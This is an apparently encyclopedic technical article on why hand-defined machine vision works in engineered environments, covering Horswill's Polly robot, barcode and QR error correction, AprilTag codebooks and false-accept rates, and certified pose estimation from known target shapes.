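# Engineered environments where hand-defined machine vision works reliably

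## Hand-written visual definitions and built environments

Machine vision programs turn camera images into statements about a scene, such as "a pedestrian is in the image" or "marker 17 is in the image." Marker 17 is a fiducial marker, a printed square from a numbered set that people stick on walls, shelves or robots so that a camera can find them. Nobody has managed to write down a complete rule for recognizing a pedestrian, but the rule for recognizing marker 17 existed before anyone printed the marker.

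An engineer writing a rule to recognize pedestrians might start with an upright shape that has two legs and a head. The rule must also include someone in a long coat, someone bent over a pram, a child on an adult's shoulders, and a pair of shins visible under a parked van, but exclude a poster of a runner, a shop dummy and a reflection in a window. Each correction refers to other things, such as coats, prams and vans, that have no written rule either, and all of them must ultimately be defined in terms of pixel brightness. People classify most of these cases effortlessly but cannot write out how they do it.

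The designer of marker 17 worked in the other direction, starting with the rule and making the object fit it. The designer chose a pattern of black and white cells inside a black border and gave it the number 17. A program can look for a dark four-sided outline, straighten it, divide it into cells, read each cell as black or white, and compare the result with the list of numbered patterns. The definition of marker 17 leaves no borderline cases, but the program can still fail if the photograph is blurred, has glare, or shows a thumb over one corner.

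A *hand-written definition* like this is an explicit rule, set by people rather than learned from examples, for which images count as showing a given thing. For pedestrians, engineers instead use a *learned detector*, a program, usually a neural network, whose rule comes from fitting it to example images, such as street photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. That rule consists of a great many numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether it matches the meaning of "pedestrian". Counting the detector's errors on photographs kept out of the fitting is useful, but it doesn't directly compare the rule with that meaning.

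The difference matters when someone wants a guarantee. A *formal specification* of a vision system states the *environment assumptions*, which are conditions the surroundings must meet, and the *guarantee*, which is what the system does whenever those conditions hold. For example, if marker 17 is wholly in view, between one and three metres from the camera and under at least 200 lux of light, then the program reports 17 and no other number. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification in every case the assumptions allow. Testing cannot cover every case, because there are about 10^7398 possible grey images of even 64 by 48 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

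Engineers can't prove that a learned detector recognises pedestrians correctly, because nobody can state precisely which images show a pedestrian. They can prove narrower facts, for instance that the detector's answer on one particular photograph stays the same under any small change to the pixels, but such a proof covers only images nearly identical to that photograph.

A *false accept* occurs when the program reports a valid code or target that is not there, or reports the wrong one. For example, it might output 17 when the camera faces a window grille or marker 19. A *missed read* occurs when the program fails to report a code or target that is there, perhaps because a lamp has washed out half the cells. Which error is worse depends on the job. A warehouse scanner that misses a label can try again, but if it reads the wrong number, the warehouse ships the wrong parcel. For a car that has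 to detect people, a missed read is worse because it can kill someone.

### Cheques

Banks adapted cheques for machine reading long before cameras were much use. In the 1950s no machine could reliably read arbitrary print, let alone handwriting. At the end of the decade American banks settled on a set of fourteen characters, the ten digits and four special symbols, printed along the bottom edge of the cheque in ink containing iron oxide. The reader magnetises the ink and draws the characters past a head that senses the magnetic field. The signal rises and falls with the ink under the head, and the designers gave the digits blocky swellings so that each produces a distinct waveform. A signature or rubber stamp across the digits does little harm, because ordinary ink is not magnetic.

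OCR-A, a typeface from 1968, did a similar job for optical readers. Its strokes have an even width, and its designers exaggerated the shapes so that a machine would not mistake a zero for the letter O. People can still read both alphabets.

The customer wrote the amount on the cheque by hand. Because handwriting was hard for a machine to read, a clerk read the amount and keyed it in, and a machine printed it in magnetic characters beside the account number. If the clerk mistyped the amount, the sorter would read the wrong figure exactly as printed.

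### Enveloping

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Floridi (2011) calls this kind of rearrangement *enveloping*. In robotics, the envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. He argues that engineers get useful work out of limited machines by fitting a suitable space around them. The envelope can be part of the machine, like the closed box of a dishwasher, or it can be built around the machines inside a factory's walls. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) writes that car makers build artificial environments around industrial robots rather than unleashing them on the world.

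Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, contrasts the dishwasher with a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink. The robot might use an abrasive brush on a nonstick pan or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. The dishwasher does not have to identify each item or decide whether it is safe to wash, because the person who loaded it has already done so.

Floridi applied the idea broadly. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had come to suit them, and counted radio tags, sensors and financial markets full of machine-readable data as further examples. Floridi also tied the idea to a belief that true machine intelligence was making no progress. That belief has aged badly, but the description of the practice does not depend on it.

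The algorithm inside an envelope does not need a hand-written definition. Robbins wants envelopes for algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and asks that people know the machine's training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. A program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign can be acceptable on those terms, even though nobody can say how it decides. This is a reasonable standard for deciding where to use a learned detector, but it does not guarantee correct classifications, because knowing that every input is a picture of a mole does not yield a rule for which moles are malignant.

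### Polly and the carpet

The idea of enveloping is too loose for an engineer to work out which feature of the box does which job, or what stops working if one of them changes. The closest thing to a formal account comes from the roboticist Ian Horswill, who built a robot named Polly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1990s. Polly gave simple tours of one floor of the artificial intelligence laboratory, in a building that nobody had altered for it. According to *Polly* (Horswill, 1993), the robot processed fifteen 64-by-48-pixel images a second and ran on fewer than a thousand lines of code, excluding device drivers and data structures.

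One of Polly's tasks was to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* starts with stereo vision, which looks like a general solution. A program matches distinctive features between images from two cameras and uses each feature's sideways shift to calculate its position in space. It then projects the features down onto the floor plane and treats any floor with nothing projected onto it as free.

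The laboratory carpet looked blank from a distance, so stereo had no features to match. It could work there only by assuming a flat surface wherever it found no features. That assumption suits offices but fails at the edge of a blank cliff. The "general" method therefore had a hidden assumption too. Horswill warns that designers can easily miss such assumptions because they unconsciously pick test data that fit them.

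Horswill then replaces stereo with something much simpler, one step at a time, and names the condition that each step needs.

To choose between left and right, the robot only has to compare distances, so it can use any quantity that always increases with distance instead of measuring in metres.

Next comes the *ground-plane constraint*: every obstacle rests on a flat floor, is completely in view, and touches the floor over its whole footprint. A pyramid standing on its base qualifies, and one balanced on its point does not. Under this condition the height of an obstacle's lowest point in the image can replace its distance. Take a camera with focal length f at height h above the floor, tilted down by an angle θ. A floor point at distance n ahead then appears at image height

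v(n) = f (n sin θ − h cos θ) / (n cos θ + h sin θ),

and the slope of this function is f h / (n cos θ + h sin θ)², which is always positive. Farther points on the floor therefore always appear higher in the picture. A table shows why the condition about footprints is there. Its top overhangs its legs, and since the edge of the top is above the floor, it appears higher in the image than the floor beneath it. The rule would place that edge farther away than it is.

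The program still has to tell obstacle pixels from floor pixels, which in general is at least as hard as measuring distance. Horswill gives chameleons and snipers as examples of hard cases. The task becomes easy under the *background-texture constraint*, which requires even light, a floor with no coarse markings (none with a spatial frequency below some value ω), obstacles that all have some coarse markings, and nothing in view closer than d focal lengths. Moving a surface farther away or tilting it away can only make its pattern look finer. A filter that responds only to frequencies below dω will therefore not respond to the floor, and Horswill concludes that any response marks an obstacle.

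This argument holds for the floor but less strictly for obstacles than Horswill's lemma implies, because an obstacle's pattern also looks finer from far away and can fall outside the filter's range. In practice the obstacle's outline helps, since even a plain object triggers an edge detector at its boundary if its brightness differs from the carpet's.

After these steps, almost nothing of stereo vision remains. The program starts at the bottom of each image column, moves up until it reaches a textured pixel, and records that pixel's height. The robot turns toward the side with the tallest columns of blank carpet.

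Horswill's general statement uses the word *habitat* for the set of environments in which a mechanism works. If g is the general mechanism, s the simple one, and C₁ to Cₙ the constraints used along the way, then

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

The simple routine works at least wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. This amounts to a formal specification, with the constraints as assumptions about the environment. It also shows which simplification each assumption allows. In a building with a patterned carpet of one distinctive colour, an engineer would replace the texture filter with a colour filter and keep the rest. The source code would not show these assumptions. Horswill notes that the flatness of the floor would appear in neither the stereo program nor the carpet program, except perhaps in a comment.

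Polly's failures fit the analysis well. Horswill reports that, of the floors where the robot was tried in its building, from the third to the ninth, it failed only on the ninth, where it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. It also stopped for strong shadows and, until Horswill added a special rule, for the boundary between two carpets of different colours. In each case, the floor broke the texture constraint and the robot falsely accepted an obstacle. On a visit to Brown University, the robot could instead miss a wall where its boundary with the floor was too faint for the edge detector.

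Polly was weaker at recognising places. It identified the kitchen by comparing the view with stored pictures, and succeeded in eight of ten trials heading west and all ten heading east. After somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, it could no longer recognise the kitchen when heading west.

The basic steering had run for hundreds of hours, a lot for a mobile robot in 1993, but Horswill doesn't report faults per hour, so the record shows that it worked but not how often it failed. The proofs assume that the floor is flat and plain, and cannot establish that a real floor is. Horswill calls such constraints "partial theories of the environment" and says that theories must be tested.

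### Keeping the world that way

Polly worked in a building that had not been modified for it. At about the same time, the planning researchers Hammond and Converse (1991) wrote in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that the regularities an agent relies on, if it stays in one place, "can be created and maintained, rather than discovered". Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already begun to sort the kinds of stability an agent can impose and their trade-offs. Hammond, Converse and Grass later used the word *stabilization* for such habits, such as putting the hammer back where it belongs.

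Hospitals are a good example of stabilisation. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill point out that nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile. Hospitals therefore arrange space and routines so that staff can judge sterility from visible facts: a tongue depressor in its paper wrapper counts as clean, and one in the bin counts as dirty. Staff follow these routines whether or not they are needed at that moment, and would keep washing their hands even in a hospital with no patients. A vision system could apply the definition "in a wrapper", but it would identify clean instruments reliably only if staff never put dirty ones in wrappers.

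Stabilising a place for one purpose can make it worse for another. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, Kirsh mentions that chimpanzees leave stones where they crack nuts, which saves them a search next time but may also alert predators. Robbins similarly worries that if roads are rebuilt for driverless cars, people who cannot afford one might be left with the crumbling roads that remain.

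### Three ways to constrain a world

These cases combine three measures that fail in different ways. People can mark the objects, as the banks did with magnetic digits and as shops do with barcodes. They can control the viewing conditions, including the lighting, distance, angle and background. They can also exclude everything else, so that only a few expected things can appear in front of the sensor.

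Marking gives the most exact definition because the designer picks the pattern, but unlike the other two, it depends on an *attachment assumption*: the label is fixed to the thing it names and to nothing else. The user needs this assumption to learn about the thing from a program that reads only its label. It fails for the mistyped cheque and for a dirty instrument in a clean wrapper.

Controlling how an object is viewed makes its appearance predictable without changing the object. Polly's narrow corridors provided some of this control without extra engineering, because the robot could see a landmark from only a few directions. On an inspection bench, an engineer has to set up the lighting and camera, and the view stays controlled until the lamp ages or someone bumps the camera.

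A visual definition can be extremely crude if other objects are kept out of the area. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening of a dangerous machine, can treat any interruption as a person because nothing else should be there. This depends on the fence around the machine and on nobody finding another way in.

One installation can use all three. A cheque sorter reads magnetic-ink digits from paper that moves past the head at a known speed, and nobody else may print magnetic ink in the strip where the digits appear. The fully enveloped road that Robbins describes would have signs and lane lines that emit signals. It would have no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and its cars could never leave it.

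Cars on that road would not need a definition of a pedestrian, because their program would deal only with signals that engineers had specified. But the guarantee would now hold only if no pedestrian is on the road, so the environment assumptions would contain the word that nobody could define. Whether reshaping the environment removes the specification problem or only moves it depends largely on whether anyone can check the assumption without first solving the original problem. A light meter can check the lamp over an inspection bench, but checking that a road has no people on it requires someone or something that can recognise a person, unless a barrier keeps everyone out.

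## Coding theory: what barcodes and fiducial markers guarantee

Designers can choose barcodes and fiducial markers so that damage rarely turns one valid pattern into another. They usually do this by leaving most possible patterns unused. If a smudge changes a few bars or cells, the result is then probably an unused pattern, and the machine can reject it or work out which valid pattern it came from. Coding theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many errors a set of patterns can survive. Its proofs apply to strings of digits or bits, so they don't cover the earlier step of extracting the string from a photograph.

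### Supermarket barcodes

The Universal Product Code (UPC), which American shops have scanned since 1974, encodes a twelve-digit number as black bars and white spaces. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *EAN/UPC bar code symbology specification* (2025), defines every width as a multiple of a *module*, traditionally 0.33 mm. Each digit occupies seven modules, split into two bars and two spaces of one to four modules each. In the left half of the barcode, for example, a 4 is a space of one module, a bar of one, a space of three and a bar of two. Only the proportions matter, so the barcode's size in the image can vary.

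Two thin bars with a thin space between them, the *guard bars*, mark each end of the symbol, and a similar five-module pattern separates the halves. The barcode reader uses these patterns to find where the digits begin and how wide a module is. With 42 modules of digits in each half, the whole symbol is 95 modules wide.

There are twenty ways to split seven modules into a space, a bar, a space and a bar. In ten of them the bars add up to an odd number of modules, and the left half of the barcode uses those ten for its digits. The right half uses the same widths with black and white exchanged, so its bars add up to an even number. A scanner that crosses the packet upside down therefore reads even digits first and can reverse the number. The scanner can also detect many misreadings by checking these totals. If it places an edge inside a digit one module too far left or right, one bar gains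 or loses a module, and the total is no longer odd or even as that half requires.

The last of the twelve digits is a *check digit*, calculated from the other eleven. GS1's *How to calculate a check digit manually*, from the organisation that administers the numbers, gives the rule: multiply the digits alternately by 3 and 1, add the results, and choose the check digit that brings the sum up to a multiple of ten. For 03600029145 the sum is

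3 × (0 + 6 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 5) + (3 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 4) = 42 + 16 = 58,

so the check digit is 2 and the full number is 036000291452.

A single wrong digit changes the sum by d or 3d, where d is the size of the error, from 1 to 9. Neither is a multiple of 10, because 3 and 10 have no common factor. The check therefore detects every single-digit error, but it can't identify which digit is wrong.

The check digit is less reliable at catching swaps of two neighbouring digits. Swapping digits a and b changes 3a + b to 3b + a, a difference of 2(b − a), which is a multiple of ten whenever a and b differ by 5. GS1's worked example, the thirteen-digit number 6291041500213, contains such a pair. Its multipliers start with 1 instead of 3. Swapping the 5 and the 0 beside it gives 6291041050213, which lowers the sum from 57 to 47 and leaves the check digit at 3. Of the ninety ordered pairs of different digits,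 ten differ by 5, so the check misses one in nine of the possible swaps.

People sometimes swap digits when they type the number by hand, but a scanner is more likely to misread the widths of bars, for instance because ink has spread and fattened them. One defence is to measure from the left edge of one bar to the left edge of the next, since spreading ink moves both edges equally. But in the UPC a 1 and a 7 have the same edge-to-edge distances, and so do a 2 and an 8, so the scanner has to measure the bars themselves to tell these digits apart. George Laurer, the IBM engineer who designed the code, later admitted that these four digits caused most of the scanners' read errors.

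The check digit doesn't always catch misread digits. Suppose ink spread has widened every bar by slightly more than half a module and the scanner doesn't correct for it. A 1 in the left half is then read as a 7, and a 7 in the right half, where the colours are reversed, is read as a 1. The valid number 001000700006 becomes 007000100006, and the two errors cancel in the sum. Both digits still pass the odd-even test, because two bars in each have widened. The check digit would miss two random digit errors one time in nine, but on this label it misses the errors from this ink spread every time.

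### Finding and repairing a QR code

The QR code, which Hara Masahiro developed in 1994 at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, can correct errors as well as detect them. A square *finder pattern* in each of three corners lets a scanner locate the code. According to the Japan Patent Office's *QR Code (DENSO WAVE INCORPORATED)*, Hara searched printed matter for a black-to-white ratio that seldom occurs there and chose 1:1:3:1:1 for the pattern.

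Each finder pattern has a black centre three modules wide, surrounded by a white ring and then a black ring, each one module wide. A straight line through the middle crosses alternating black and white stretches in the ratio 1:1:3:1:1. This ratio is the same at any angle, because slanting the line lengthens all five stretches by the same factor. A program can therefore look for finder patterns by scanning each row of the image for this ratio. The corner without a finder pattern then shows which way up the code is.

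The claim that this proportion seldom appears elsewhere is what Horswill would call a partial theory of the environment. It came from looking at printed material, and a wallpaper pattern could have the same proportion. A chance match does little harm here, though, because the program still has to read valid data from the area between the corners.

The repairs use a method called *Reed–Solomon correction*. In a small example with ordinary numbers, the message is 1 and 3. A straight line through these values at positions 0 and 1 on a graph reaches 5 and 7 at positions 2 and 3, and the printed code contains all four numbers. If dirt later turns the 5 into a 9, one line still passes through three of the four points, and every other line passes through at most two. The reader can therefore correct the 9 to a 5.

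A QR code does this with *codewords* of eight modules, each representing a number from 0 to 255. A message of k codewords determines a curve (a polynomial of degree less than k), and the encoder adds more points from that curve until there are n in total. Two such curves can share at most k − 1 points, so any two valid sets of codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 places. A reader can therefore repair up to (n − k)/2 wrong codewords, rounded down. The arithmetic uses a finite number system with 256 elements, so every point on the curve fits in a codeword.

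Each repair thus requires two extra codewords. In an example from Ozeki's *QR Code Technology*, a message of 100 codewords with 100 added for correction survives the loss of any 50, a quarter of the total. QR codes come in four levels of protection, and Seagull Scientific's *Error Correction (QR Code)* lists the share of codewords each can restore: about 7% for level L, 15% for M, 25% for Q and 30% for H. Higher levels leave less room for the message. GS1 UK's *Error correction levels* suggests the lowest level for a code on a screen, where it won't get scratched, and a medium level for a product in a shop.

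These percentages do not translate directly into area. Black Ice's *ERROR CORRECTION* notes that the number of correctable errors depends on the size of the symbol and where the errors fall. Eight damaged modules can spoil just one codeword if they all belong to it, or eight if each belongs to a different one. The correction also doesn't cover the finder patterns, so if a sticker hides one of them, a reader may never reach the codewords, even if they are all intact.

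### Reading an AprilTag

A person scanning a QR code usually points the phone at it. A robot needs markers that its camera can find without help, at a distance, at an angle and in uneven light, and it usually also needs the marker's pose (its position and orientation). Such markers need large cells, so they can carry little data. Olson's *AprilTag* presented such a system in 2011, with a payload of perhaps 12 bits.

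A widely used set of these markers is called 36h11. Each marker encodes 36 bits in a six-by-six grid of black and white cells, surrounded by a black border and a white margin. The 11 is the set's minimum *Hamming distance*, which means that any two of its markers differ in at least 11 cells.

Olson's original program first calculates how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at every pixel. It groups neighbouring pixels with similar results and fits a straight line to each group, noting which side of the line is dark. It then looks for four lines that could form the outline of a marker, each starting near the end of the one before. It allows a gap of up to twice the line's length plus five pixels, so it can still find a marker when a finger covers part of the border.

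This leniency also produces many false candidates. In one of Olson's sample pictures, which contains two markers, the program finds four quadrilaterals. One of the extra shapes consists of three edges of a marker and an edge of the paper, and the other surrounds a single data cell. Olson deliberately accepts false candidates and relies on the code to reject them later.

Wang and Olson's *AprilTag 2* replaced this stage. The new program first converts the image to black and white, setting the threshold for each small area halfway between the lightest and darkest pixels nearby. It joins touching pixels of the same colour into regions, traces the boundary between each black region and each white one, and tries to fit four corners to every boundary. Handling each pair of regions separately keeps two markers far from the camera apart even if only one white pixel lies between them. The program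 no longer recovers markers whose borders are partly covered. Wang and Olson had learned that most users reject markers with any wrong bits, which partly covered markers often have.

Once the program has four corners, it can undo the perspective. A point (x, y) on a flat marker appears in the image at

u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1).

This mapping is called a *homography*. Each corner gives one equation for u and one for v, so four corners give the eight equations needed to find the eight unknowns, a to h. The program can then calculate where the centre of each cell lies in the photograph. If it also has the camera's focal length and the marker's printed size, it can calculate the pose from the same eight numbers. The formula holds only for flat markers, so *What Are AprilTags?*, WPILib's guide for school robotics teams, tells them to mount their tags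 on a rigid backing.

Next the program has to decide which cells are white, and a white cell in shadow can be darker than a black cell in sunlight. The border solves this problem, because the program already has its position and knows from the design which parts are black and which are white. Olson fits one brightness model to the white samples and another to the black ones, each of the form

I(x, y) = Ax + Bxy + Cy + D,

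and puts the threshold for each cell halfway between the two. Suppose white measures 200 and black 60 on the left side of a marker, but only 90 and 20 on the right, which is in shade. The threshold is then 130 on the left and 55 on the right, and a white cell on the right, at 90, still counts as white. With only four coefficients, the model can follow a gradual change of light but not the sharp edge of a shadow that falls across the middle of the grid.

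That leaves a string of 36 bits, which the program looks up in the *codebook*, the list of valid markers. It may allow a few wrong bits, and it tries the string in all four orientations because the marker may be on its side. Wang and Olson speed this up by storing every pattern within two bits of a valid code in advance. For 36h11, the resulting table has 391,529 entries and explicitly defines which patterns count as markers.

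### The codebook

The program that builds the codebook goes through candidate patterns one by one and keeps a candidate only if it is far enough from every pattern already kept. It checks the distance under all four rotations, because otherwise one marker might look like another when rotated. A marker must also differ enough from its own rotations, or the reader could not tell which way up it is.

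The required distance also keeps some common objects from being mistaken for markers. A plain square, a regular window grille and a chessboard all look the same after half a turn. If such a pattern differs from a valid code in k cells, it also differs in k cells from the same code turned upside down, so the code and its upside-down copy differ in at most 2k cells. Since they must differ in at least 11, k is at least 6, which is more than the one or two wrong bits that most programs tolerate.

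Other simple patterns have no such symmetry, for example a square whose top third is black. Olson excludes these by counting how many rectangles it takes to draw a pattern. A solid square takes one, and a white stripe across a black square takes two, because the white rectangle can go on top of the black one. He leaves out of the codebook any candidate that needs fewer than about ten rectangles. The idea is that simple shapes are much more common in ordinary scenes than complicated ones. Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, in *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, later compared three ways of measuring complexity and chose the total length of the edges between black and white cells instead.

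Earlier systems lacked this spacing. ARToolKit, from 1999, used a black border with any picture inside it, such as a letter A, and compared what the camera saw with a stored copy of each picture. Each comparison took time, and it was hard to find many pictures that differed enough. *ARTag, a Fiducial Marker System Using Digital Techniques* (Fiala, 2005) replaced the pictures with bits, protected them with checksums and error correction, and offered up to 2,002 different markers. Olson puts the smallest distance between two ARTag codes at 4. A program that corrects one wrong bit will therefore reject a marker with two wrong bits, but it may mistake a marker with three for a different one.

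The same reasoning gives a much stronger guarantee for 36h11. Suppose the program corrects up to two wrong bits. If the camera misreads e cells of a marker, the result is e bits away from the right code and at least 11 − e bits away from any other. With one or two errors, the program reports the right marker. With three to eight, the result is more than two bits away from every valid code, so the program rejects it. The program can report the wrong marker only if there are nine or more errors.

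The environment assumption is that the program has found the marker's outline correctly and misread no more than eight of its 36 cells. The guarantee is that it will then not report a wrong number. The proof covers every combination of up to eight misread cells, whatever caused the errors, so it doesn't assume that errors are random. Anyone can check the distances between codes by comparing every pair in every rotation, which takes fewer than 700,000 comparisons.

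### The chance that random bits pass

The guarantee about wrong bits applies only when a marker is present. Most four-sided shapes in a photograph are windows, books, switches and patches of noise, and the codebook must also reject these. Olson estimates how often it will fail to do so by assuming that such a shape produces 36 random bits. The chance of a false accept is then the number of patterns the program accepts divided by the number of possible patterns.

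For each valid code the program accepts the code itself, 36 patterns with one bit changed, and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 patterns with two bits changed, which makes 667. With 587 codes, the predicted rate is

587 × 667 / 2³⁶ = 391,529 / 68,719,476,736 ≈ 0.00057%,

or one candidate in about 175,000. Wang and Olson state the same rate.

Olson's first paper gives a total of 2,221 codes for a set called 36h10, but its table of predicted false accepts for that set is consistent with only about 767, so either the count or the table is wrong. The figure of 587 codes for 36h11 is reliable. Krogius and colleagues and WPILib both give it, and the library's source code, in the copy that the robotics software project ROS publishes, lists exactly 587 codes.

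However, this calculation counts only one orientation, while the decoder that Wang and Olson describe tries each string in all four, so a random string gets four chances to match. The codes and their rotations are too far apart for a string to match in two different ways. The rate is therefore exactly four times as high, about 0.0023%, or one candidate in 44,000. Krogius and colleagues also count only one orientation in their predictions for their newer sets. So a bench test that finds somewhat more false accepts than these papers predict doesn't show that real scenes produce more of them than random bits do.

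The number of wrong bits to repair is up to the user, and each additional bit makes false accepts far more common. For 36h11, with all four orientations counted, the choice looks like this:

| Wrong bits repaired | Wrong bits always rejected | Patterns accepted per code | Random candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 in 29 million |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 37 | 1 in 791,000 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 667 | 1 in 44,000 |
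| 3 | 4 to 7 | 7,807 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | 66,712 | 1 in 440 |
| 5 | none | 443,704 | 1 in 66 |

These rates are per candidate, and Wang and Olson's program found about 32 candidates per image in a large collection of ordinary photographs. At that density, random bits would produce a false accept about once in 1,400 images when the program repairs two wrong bits, or about every 45 seconds for a camera taking 30 images a second. If the program repairs none, the interval would be more than eight hours. Wang and Olson found far fewer false accepts in real photographs than the random model predicts, but a designer who had only the model would have good reason to turn the repairs off, as most users do.

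A longer code also lowers the false-accept rate. Krogius and colleagues moved some of the data cells outside the border, which made room for 41 bits on a smaller grid. The resulting set, 41h12, has 2,115 markers that differ from one another in at least 12 bits. By the same calculation, its false-accept rate with two repairs is about a seventh of the rate for 36h11. The project's instructions on GitHub now recommend 41h12 for most uses.

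### What the mathematics leaves out

The codebook guarantee does not cover whether the program finds a marker, so a program that rejected every image would still satisfy it. Detection depends on blur, distance, angle, glare and occlusion. Coding theory helps with these only by correcting a few misread cells after the program has located the marker's outline.

The guarantee covers only errors in a correctly placed grid. If the program puts one corner of the outline in the wrong place, the grid shifts across the marker and many cells change at once, so more than eight bits can be wrong. This happened with the false candidate that Olson's program built from three edges of a marker and the edge of the paper. The codebook rejected that candidate, but the guarantee didn't ensure that it would.

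Errors in real images do not behave like random bits. Wang and Olson found that false accepts were most likely in noisy parts of an image. False accepts may also persist. If a patch of gravel happens to match a code and the camera stays still, the next image will probably show the same match. Because the two images are not independent, requiring the marker to appear in both does not square the already tiny probability of a false accept.

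The distance between codes protects against accidental misreadings but not against deliberate deception. The University of Michigan's *AprilTag* page provides images of every marker, which anyone can print. A second copy of marker 17 is still a valid marker 17, so a program that reports it has decoded it correctly. A longer code, such as a QR code, has room for a digital signature, a number that only the issuer can calculate. A reader can use the signature to detect an invented message, but not a photocopy of a signed code, because the copy carries the same valid signature.

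Copying a label can break the attachment assumption by putting the same label on something else. The ISO/IEC barcode standard defines how bars represent digits, but explicitly excludes the content of the number and the rules for using it from its scope. If a shop worker sticks the label for rice on a bag of sugar, the check digit will still be correct.

The Japan Patent Office describes a system for which the Tokyo transport authority put QR code stickers on train doors so that the platform doors could open and close with them. A camera reads the stickers. Reed–Solomon correction can restore a sticker's message if it gets scratched, but it offers no protection if the sticker comes off and somebody puts it back on the wrong door.

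How hard it is to check that a marker is on the right object depends on the object. In the robotics competition that WPILib supports, the organisers put AprilTags at known places around the field. A robot reads a tag's number, looks up the tag's position, and calculates its own position from that. If someone swaps two tags, the robot will read both correctly but get its own position wrong. An official with a plan of the field and a tape measure can find this mistake before the match. Checking that a barcoded wristband is on the right hospital patient is harder, because it requires confirming the patient's identity, which the barcode was meant to establish.

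## Mathematical proof: measuring a target of known shape

The spacing of codes helps prevent errors in reading a marker's number, but not errors in calculating its pose. An AprilTag program calculates a single estimate of the pose from the marker's four corners, without giving a limit on the error. Many robots work well enough without such a limit, but an aircraft landing by camera needs one that holds on every approach, including untested ones.

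Engineers can try to prove such a limit for any flat target whose exact shape they know. These targets include fiducial markers and objects standardised for human eyes, such as road signs and the stripes and digits painted at the end of a runway.

### Which image each pose produces

Take a corner of a sign at position (X, Y) on its flat face. Relative to the camera, that corner is at

(X′, Y′, Z′) = R · (X, Y, 0) + T,

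where the matrix R turns the sign by three angles and T shifts it by three distances. These six numbers are the pose. In the *pinhole* model, which treats the lens as a single point, the corner appears in an image w pixels wide and h pixels high at

u = f X′/Z′ + w/2, v = f Y′/Z′ + h/2,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Straight edges stay straight, so a program can join up the corners and switch on every pixel that the shape touches. This gives one black-and-white image, I(ξ), for every pose ξ.

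The rule is a hand-written definition: an ideal image shows the sign at pose ξ if it equals I(ξ).

Recovering the pose from an image is harder because pixels are coarse. With a focal length of 533 pixels, a camera directly facing a sign 406 mm wide from one metre away sees it as about 217 pixels wide. One centimetre further back, the sign is 215 pixels wide, and one millimetre further back, the image may not change at all. Each image can come from several poses, so no program can recover the exact pose. The specification therefore requires a set of poses that includes the true one.

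Let Ξ be the range of poses that matter, and let the *noise budget* τ be the largest number of pixels in which the photograph J may differ from the ideal image. If the program answers with the set S(J), the property to prove is

‖J − I(ξ)‖₁ ≤ τ ⇒ ξ ∈ S(J), for every ξ in Ξ and every J.

The expression on the left counts the differing pixels. A program that always returned the whole set Ξ would satisfy this condition, just as a marker reader that rejected every image would never report a wrong number. A proof is therefore useful only if the sets the program returns are small.

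### Discarding boxes of poses

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes such a set by elimination. It divides the pose range into hundreds or thousands of six-dimensional boxes, each covering a small range of positions and angles, and discards those that contain no pose compatible with the photograph.

Much of the work happens before anyone switches on the camera. For each box, the program calculates where each corner of the target could appear if the pose were anywhere in that box. The sines and cosines in R make this awkward, so the program replaces each with a straight line and a margin. For an angle x between 30° and 90°, measured in radians, it uses

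sin x = 0.4851x + 0.2981 ± 0.0602.

The true sine always stays within that band. Each corner then has a region of the image that is guaranteed to contain it, and joining these regions gives a zone that contains the whole target for every pose in the box. The proof works because the regions are never too small, though they may be somewhat too large.

The program discards every box whose zone does not cover all the lit pixels in the photograph. If the photograph is noisy, the program must allow up to τ stray pixels outside the zone. It always keeps the box containing the true pose, because that box's zone covers every pixel the target could have lit.

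Next the program trims the surviving boxes. Each real corner must be in one of the lit pixels in its region, which rules out part of the box. Suppose a box covers distances from 1.0 to 1.2 metres and the other five numbers of the pose are known. The 406 mm sign would be 217 pixels wide at the near end of the box and 181 at the far end. If it is 200 pixels wide in the photograph, give or take one, its distance must be between 1.078 and 1.089 metres. In the real calculation the other five numbers are uncertain too. The program also widens its limits by the error of its straight-line approximations, so that it can't cut away the true pose.

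Ladner and colleagues first simulated an aircraft landing at 100 random poses, with three runway markings as targets. They then took 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign with an *event camera*, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and so pick up edges well. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. The certified set contained the true pose every time. The averages were:

| Target | Boxes at start | Boxes after filtering | Final set, share of pose range | Time per image |
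|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number 30, simulated | 5,979 | 42 | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Runway letter R, simulated | 3,966 | 29 | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 1,405 | 31 | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Sign, raw images | 666 | 89 | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
| Sign, after noise removal | 666 | 49 | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

The simulated images come from the same formula as the proof, so they test the program but not the assumptions. The real images test both, although a program that failed on 2% of images would still handle 138 in a row without failing about one time in sixteen.

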